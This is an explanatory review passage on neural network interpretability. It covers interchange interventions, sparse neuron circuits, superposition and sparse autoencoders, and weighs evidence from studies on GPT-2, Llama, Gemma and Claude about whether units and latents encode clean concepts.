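In language models, ablating (removing) a unit can't by itself test whether the unit encodes a particular concept, because it might damage the output for other reasons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* therefore used interchange interventions, which replace a unit's activation on one text with its activation on another. If the unit carries the concept that distinguishes the two texts, the output should change to match the output for the second text.

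For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a unit encodes the year, giving it the activation it had for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. In general, let $M(b)$ be the model's state when it processes the text $b$, $z$ the activation of unit $a$ on another text $s$, and $\tau$ the function that reads off the answer. The test is whether

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big).$$

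Huang, Geiger and colleagues designed the test and wrote two tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with 256 pairs of texts per task. They chose units whose GPT-4 descriptions mentioned the concept, and changed between 1% and 100% of a layer at a time. On most tasks, changing these units had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones. It had more effect on the number tasks, but still far less than changing units chosen because their activations correlated with the concept.

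Huang and colleagues estimated that these effects require changing hundreds of units, and they found no task where changing one was enough. In the first layer, the 20% of units with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. In GPT-2 XL, that is about 1,280 of 6,400 units. Later layers had an effect only when they changed several consecutive layers together.

This is strong evidence against using the descriptions to decide which units to edit. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are false, because both texts in a pair contained the concept. A unit that detects years in general might have the same activation for 2023 and 2000, so swapping the two values would change nothing. To test such a unit, researchers would need to compare a text that contains a year with one that doesn't. A unit's activation is also a single number, so it can't easily specify which of many possible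 answers the model should give.

### Small circuits in language models

Huang and colleagues chose units by their descriptions or by what activated them. Researchers have more recently chosen units by their estimated effect on the output and found much smaller groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for a circuit, or set of connected units, responsible for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents".

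For each unit, they multiplied the difference between its activations on a singular and a plural sentence by an estimate of how strongly the unit affects the choice of verb. They kept the top-ranked units and mean-ablated the rest. The score $m$ was the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. For a circuit $C$, the intact model $M$ and a version $\varnothing$ with every unit ablated,

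$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 when everything else is ablated. Ablating the circuit and keeping everything else should score 0, which would show that no other units can do the same job. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP units came close to both targets. The ranking used 300 sentence pairs, and the test used 40 others per task.

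Circuits made from MLP units, which have their own nonlinear function, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from positions in the MLP layers' outputs, which have no nonlinear function of their own. This result fits the earlier explanation for why BERT's neurons behaved like random directions.

The finding that 200 units are enough applies only to choosing between two verb forms in a model that still does everything else. Mean ablation keeps whatever the test sentences have in common, such as their grammatical structure, so the circuit mainly has to supply the difference between singular and plural. The ablation also appears to have left the model's attention layers, which move information between words, working normally.

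Arora and colleagues also found a single unit with a large effect. They gave a version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of one unit in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2. For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. The unit's automatic description mentioned the word "is" in connection with state capitals, so here the description did suggest the right role. But the unit seems to control only whether the model names a capital, while other units determine which one.

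On the Dallas question, the method selected 257 units. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. But they chose the strength of each change separately, and the 23 units are the easiest of the 257 to interpret. This is good evidence that some interpretable units have the expected effects, but not that the whole circuit is interpretable.

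The size of a change can also affect what researchers conclude about a unit. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post based on about 20 hours of work with Gemma-2-2B, describes a unit that slightly favoured place names over the word "the" when its activation rose moderately. Removing the unit or changing its activation by a large amount in either direction had the opposite effect. A researcher who tried only extreme changes would have misjudged what the unit does at ordinary activation levels.

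*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests whether still smaller groups of units, called "communities", are both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. Nine units formed a community for the plural ending "-s", nine for choosing between "there is" and "there are", and seven for copying from earlier text. To see which units mattered, the researchers tried every subset of each community (512 subsets for a group of nine) and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model. They used 100 prompts per community on which the full group had already passed both tests, so the results don't show how often such a small group is enough. They also kept a set of "always on" units active, so the communities were sufficient only with the support of those units.

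## Why do units mix concepts, and do sparse autoencoders separate them?

A layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts worth representing. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, while Broden, the Network Dissection dataset, labels 1,197 concepts and omits much of what helps to recognise a photograph. If the layer represented all of Broden's concepts and assigned each to a single unit, at least one unit would have to represent five or more.

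This counting argument rules out giving every concept its own unit, but it doesn't show that units must mix concepts. A network could leave out most concepts and give each of the rest its own unit. Patterns across units are plentiful, since 256 on-off units have $2^{256}$ of them, but concepts with overlapping patterns are hard to tell apart when several are present at once, as with the codes for a cat, a dog, a cow and a pig.

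### Storing more features than units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. They use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. A layer with $d$ units has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $d$.

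Their toy model starts with a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

ReLU is the rectified linear function, which replaces negative values with zero. Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of offsets. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

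$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The model had two numbers in which to store five features, and it stored more of them as they became sparser. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

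Sparsity matters because overlapping directions cause errors mainly when their features occur together. If each of the five features is present in half of all inputs, a feature that is present appears without the other four only 6% of the time, compared with 96% if each is present in 1% of inputs.

The ReLU is also essential. Without it, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions, because any overlap, positive or negative, added an error. The ReLU sets negative errors on absent features to zero. A negative offset can push small positive errors below zero, so that the ReLU removes them too.

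These experiments show that superposition can arise through ordinary training. But the networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### Three features in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a case small enough to calculate by hand. They store the amounts of red, green and blue in two numbers, using directions 120 degrees apart:

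$$w_r = (1, 0), \quad w_g = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_b = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each pair of directions has a dot product of $-\tfrac12$. The reading for red is therefore $r - \tfrac12 g - \tfrac12 b$, and the other two follow the same pattern. With no offset, the model recovers the following:

| Colour stored (red, green, blue) | Readings before the ReLU | Recovered colour |
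|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 0.33, 0, 0 | 0.33, −0.17, −0.17 | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, −0.17, −0.17 | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model stores three features, each a colour, in two numbers. It recovers a single colour perfectly. If two colours are present at full strength, it recovers both at half strength, and if one is less than half as strong as the other, it loses the weaker one. When all three are present, it can't distinguish a light salmon pink from a dark red, so storing three features in two numbers works only if at most two are present.

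Someone inspecting this layer's units would look at the two stored numbers, which are $r - \tfrac12 g - \tfrac12 b$ and about $0.87(g - b)$. The first is highest for pure red and the second for pure green, so a researcher who saw only the top examples would name them "red" and "green". Blue raises neither number, although the layer stores it as well as it stores the other two colors.

### Why interference matters most at weak activations

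In the triangle, one feature can only lower the readings of the others. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, so a feature at full strength produces a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. An offset of −0.31 removes those false readings, but also every true reading below 0.31. Without the offset, a reading of 0.3 could come from a faint feature or a strong neighbour, but a single neighbour can't produce a reading of 1.

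The same thing happens in larger layers. In a layer of 512 units, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.044. If 20 features are active at full strength, their overlaps with an absent feature partly cancel, typically leaving a false reading of about 0.2. Of 4,000 absent features, about 630 would have readings above 0.2, about five above 0.6, and almost certainly none above 1.

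This supports the earlier argument that strong responses have the best signal-to-noise ratio, but only for responses measured along a feature's own direction. A unit that gives large weights to several features can respond strongly to any of them, and its top examples will show whichever feature is strongest in the dataset.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many features can be active at once before the readings fail. They treat each feature as present or absent, and ask whether the ReLU and a suitable offset can recover exactly the right set. For $n$ features with well-spread directions in $d$ dimensions, this works with high probability for random sets of up to roughly $d/\log n$ features. It is guaranteed for every possible set only up to about $\sqrt{d}$ features when the directions are as evenly spread as possible. Because the first limit depends on $n$ only through $\log n$, a layer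 can store far more features than it has units if few are active at once.

In one example, every pair of the 50 directions in a 25-dimensional space overlaps by one seventh. The formula guarantees recovery of any three active features, but the plotted set of six is also recovered correctly. The guaranteed limit is lower because it must also hold for rare, unfavorable combinations of features.

These proofs show what suitable weights could achieve, but not that training finds them. In them, each feature is either present or absent, so they don't cover weak activations, where interference is most damaging.

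### Polysemantic units, distributed codes and superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated concepts, a code is distributed if it spreads a concept over several units, and superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units. Finding a polysemantic unit is therefore not enough to show superposition. Small examples show how one of these properties can occur without another.

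| Example | Polysemantic units? | Distributed code? | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit is active for either dogs or cars, and nothing separates the two | Yes | No | No |
| Two units store dog + car and dog − car | Yes | Yes | No |
| Units for "round", "red" and "small" store tomatoes (round, red), strawberries (red, small) and blueberries (round, small) | No | Yes | No |
| One unit is positive for day scenes and negative for night scenes | No | No | Yes |

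The last row counts as superposition because the unit stores two features in one dimension, but both features belong to a single property that a person could easily name. Superposition makes units polysemantic when the overlapping features are unrelated.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives a reason why the first row might be common. Suppose four equally likely contexts, A, B, C and D, each determine a different next word, and the model has a single unit that is either on or off. If the unit is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training would therefore favour the mixed unit, even though the model stores only one distinction in one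 unit.

Bricken and colleagues also trained language models that could activate only one unit at a time, which prevents superposition, but individual units were still polysemantic. Superposition is therefore only one possible cause of mixed units. Because of this result, they stopped trying to build language models with clean units and looked for better directions in existing models instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

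A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations and tries to rewrite them as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Nobody labels the directions or chooses concepts in advance. Let $x$ now be the list of a layer's activations for one input. The encoder computes the activation of each latent:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

The decoder then adds up the latents' directions, which are the columns of $W_d$, each multiplied by its latent's activation:

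$$\hat{x} = W_d\,f(x) + b_d.$$

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, which is small if the sum is close to the original activations. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with latent activation and so keeps most latents at zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. In the Top-K version, the encoder keeps the $k$ highest values and sets the rest to zero, so the penalty isn't needed.

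If superposition is right, the autoencoder should have more latents than the layer has units. Recovering the strengths of many features from fewer activations is impossible in general, as the colour example shows, but it can work when only a few features are active.

Bricken and colleagues used a language model with one layer of attention and one MLP layer of 512 units. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion lists of activations, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. Replacing the layer's activations with this autoencoder's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. One of the largest autoencoders kept 94.5%. These figures measure how well the latents together preserve what the layer does, not whether each latent has a clear meaning.

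### Latents at strong and weak activations

A latent, like a unit, is a scalar that someone has to name, usually from its top examples, so the question of whether its strongest responses show what it encodes still applies. Bricken and colleagues knew from earlier work that many polysemantic units seem to respond to a single concept in their top examples, and they designed their tests to cover weaker activations too.

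One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, and this was tested by using the script's character codes to identify Arabic tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training text, but 81% of the tokens that activated this latent. That share was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.

Only 25% of the weakest responses fall on Arabic script, so that label describes them badly. But Arabic is about 190 times as common among them as in the text as a whole, so they aren't pure noise.

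The latent also missed some Arabic, including several examples of the prefix "al-", where another latent responded instead. Over about 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the presence of Arabic script, so the script accounted for about 55% of the variation in activation. The corresponding correlations were 0.80 for a DNA sequence latent, 0.55 for a Hebrew latent and 0.38 for a latent for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text). The base64 figure is low partly because the automatic test for base64 also accepted other kinds of code. Bricken and colleagues chose these four latents because a program can recognise the text they respond to, so the results are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

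No single unit could replace the Arabic latent. The latent's direction had weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 units, and the unit whose activation correlated most with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

For a broader sample, the researchers divided the activations of 162 latents and units into 11 equal ranges each, from zero to the component's maximum. One of them scored 412 of these ranges without knowing which came from latents and which from units. The score reflected how clear and specific an interpretation was and how well the examples and the effect on the output matched it. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for units, so the annotator usually couldn't form a hypothesis about a unit. Ranges of stronger activation fitted the overall interpretation better than weaker ones.

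The gap between latents and units is large, but a single annotator from the research team did the scoring. Sampling equally from each activation step also gives weak activations little influence. If 90% of a latent's activations fall in the lowest step, that step still makes up only one eleventh of the sample. The median could therefore be high even if most individual activations are hard to interpret.

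Latents were also clearer than units in automated tests. In a version of the simulation test that sampled the whole range of activations, Anthropic's Claude wrote a description from examples and used it to predict activations. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for units. Claude also used the descriptions to pick out the words that a component made more likely, with 74% accuracy for latents and 58% for units, where guessing would give 50%.

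Anthropic's later study of Claude 3 Sonnet measured specificity in a similar way. Claude 3 Opus rated from 0 to 3 how well a latent's proposed meaning fitted the text at different activation levels. For the latents examined closely, strong activations mostly received high ratings, and the ratings for weak activations were less consistent.

One of these was the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming latents after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. The strongest examples can be about the bridge even if most of the activating text isn't, because weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, as in the earlier example of a unit that mixed six concepts.

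### Can we ignore weak activations?

The argument for ignoring weak activations is that each one has little effect. In a model with a single MLP layer, a latent's effect on the word scores is roughly proportional to its activation, so an activation of 0.5 has about a tenth of the effect of an activation of 5. Bricken and colleagues therefore weighted the Arabic latent's activations by their size and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. They acknowledge that the argument is less secure for deeper models, where later layers can respond in complicated ways. Some researchers have suggested hiding any latent below about half its maximum activation and reading only the rest.

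However, small effects add up, as they did for the moderate activations of ordinary units. Circuits can also use weak activations directly. For example, a later latent might add together the Golden Gate Bridge latent and one for positive sentiment. We can explain the result when the bridge latent is strongly active, but not when both are weakly active, because we don't know what the bridge latent's weak activation represents. Several latents might also each carry a little evidence of something important, such as an error in a program, and affect the output only in combination, so someone who read only the strongly active latents would miss it.

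The weak activations may be interference that later layers filter out, but they may also come from imperfections in the autoencoder. If a latent's direction is 20 degrees away from the feature it should track, that feature still produces 94% of its full activation, and another feature that lies in the direction of the tilt produces up to 34%. The top examples would then all show the intended feature, while the weak activations would include a second concept that the network keeps separate. Bricken and colleagues suggest this kind of misalignment as one explanation for the inconsistent weak activations.

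Researchers could test whether a particular latent's weak activations matter by setting only those activations to zero and measuring how the output changes. If the weak activations are interference that later layers filter out, the output should barely change. The results for ordinary units are a reason not to assume it will stay the same.

### Splitting and absorption

Even when latents are clean, a concept may be split among several of them. In one of the larger autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder uses several latents for what a smaller one represents with one. The narrow latents can be useful, since the words likely to follow "the" in a mathematical text differ from those likely to follow it in a story. But the number of latents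 for "the" depends on the autoencoder size the researcher chose, so it can't be a fact about the model alone.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found less useful splitting in GPT-2 Small, where features with only two possible values split into many latents without clear meanings. The test sentences required the model to work out which of two people receives something. The paper also describes occlusion, where latents for slightly larger features hide a smaller one that affects the output. The autoencoders did find interpretable latents, but directions learned with labels gave better control over the model.

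In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. A latent for words that start with "s" might respond to most of them but not to "short", which has its own latent. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the layer stores "starts with s" and "short" at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. One latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct both with an activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, so its penalty is lower. The top examples of the "s" latent would still all start with "s", and they would not reveal that any words were missing.

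In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this using 168,964 tokens and 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. For each letter, they took the latents that responded to at least 70% of tokens starting with that letter, then chose the one that responded to the fewest tokens overall. The tokens it responded to approximately matched the set of tokens starting with that letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and many latents seemed to follow something like "this letter near the start".

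In one autoencoder, the latent for tokens starting with "s" failed to activate on 682 of them. Another latent, for the fragment "st", activated on 306 of those 682, but also on "estanding", which doesn't start with "s". Across the study, almost none of the latents that took over tokens in this way were special cases of the general latent, and about half of the tokens they activated on didn't start with the relevant letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts rather than a specific concept taking over part of a general one.

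Their 5% figure counts a latent as active at any activation above zero, however weak. A higher threshold might improve the match for latents like the Arabic one, whose errors are mostly at weak activations. The 70% rule can also select a broad latent when absorption keeps a more precise one from firing on some of the examples it should cover. Spelling is also an odd test of a language model's concepts, because the model receives whole tokens instead of letters. The result is strong evidence that latents don't reliably match the labels people bring to them, but weaker evidence about how many latents have a clear meaning of their own.

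Zhang and colleagues also arranged the latents in a concept lattice, which records which sets of tokens lie inside which others. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the set for "st" should lie inside the set for "s". Only 0.8% of 58,104 such pairs kept this relation, and in 39% both concepts were assigned the same latent. But some of the nesting among the latents themselves made sense. When one latent's set of tokens lay mostly inside that of another fairly specific latent, the larger set corresponded to a broader category in 70% of cases, such as news media for Reuters and CNN.

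One latent may not be enough to isolate a concept, because an ordinary ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. It can pick out a concept exactly only if a boundary like this separates all of the concept's examples from everything else. If other concepts surround it, several latents are needed, and the concept is present where all of them are active at once. Each of those latents may look polysemantic by itself.

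To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on representations of photographs in ten classes and of restaurant and business reviews grouped into five classes by star rating. They used F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, to score how well the inputs that activated one or more latents matched each class. For tench, a kind of fish, the score rose from 0.45 with one latent to 0.77 when five had to be active together. With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 classes scored highest with several latents.

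The results were different for Top-K autoencoders. Across both types, 12 of the 15 classes scored best with a single Top-K latent. A latent in a Top-K autoencoder is active only if its value is among the K highest, so the other latents help determine which inputs activate it. Whether one latent is enough for a concept therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's design.

Latents in larger autoencoders also tend to respond less reliably to the kind of text that activates them. When researchers generated new text resembling the text that activates a latent, many latents that had looked interpretable often failed to respond. Top examples can't reveal this failure, because they include only text on which the latent did respond.

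### Features of the activations, or of the model?

This kind of autoencoder is trained only on one layer's activations, not on how the rest of the network uses them. Critics argue that the features it finds may therefore not be ones the model uses. In the earlier example with dogs and grass, the next layer's output didn't depend on grass, but an autoencoder would probably still learn a latent for grass because it has to reconstruct both units.

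A sparse autoencoder can also divide up information the model uses in the wrong way. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles by storing colour and shape separately, and later layers read the two properties independently. Four latents for blue, red, square and circle would describe this correctly. But if the directions are at right angles, each picture would need two active latents, with a total sparsity penalty of 2. Four latents for the four combinations would reconstruct the pictures equally well with a penalty of 1.41. The autoencoder would therefore learn "blue square" as a single feature, for the same reason that it absorbed "starts with s" into "short".

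Proponents answer that they can check latents against information the autoencoder never had. Bricken and colleagues found that the Arabic latent raised the model's scores for Arabic characters, and that removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed the latent at its highest observed activation, the model generated text that fitted their interpretation. None of this would happen if the model ignored the pattern that the latent describes.

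They also found a nearly identical latent (correlation 0.91) in a second model trained from a different random start. This is weaker evidence against the critics, because both models learned from the same data, and a pattern in that data could produce similar latents even if neither model used it.

As another control, they randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. A latent that responds to one token is very easy to describe, so a random model could produce high explanation scores without any of the richer latents, such as the one for DNA. This could reconcile the result with the 2025 study that found similar scores for trained and random models.

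The tests of effects answer the grass objection better than the "blue square" objection. Removing a "blue square" latent would take away both blue and square, so the output would change as expected from its name, even though the model treats the two properties separately. To tell "blue square" from "blue" and "square", researchers would have to look at how later layers use the directions, or test the model on a combination missing from the autoencoder's training data, such as a blue triangle. Some newer methods use more than one layer, such as by training the latents to preserve the model's final output or to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of the features that autoencoders find or whether those features are a convenient description.
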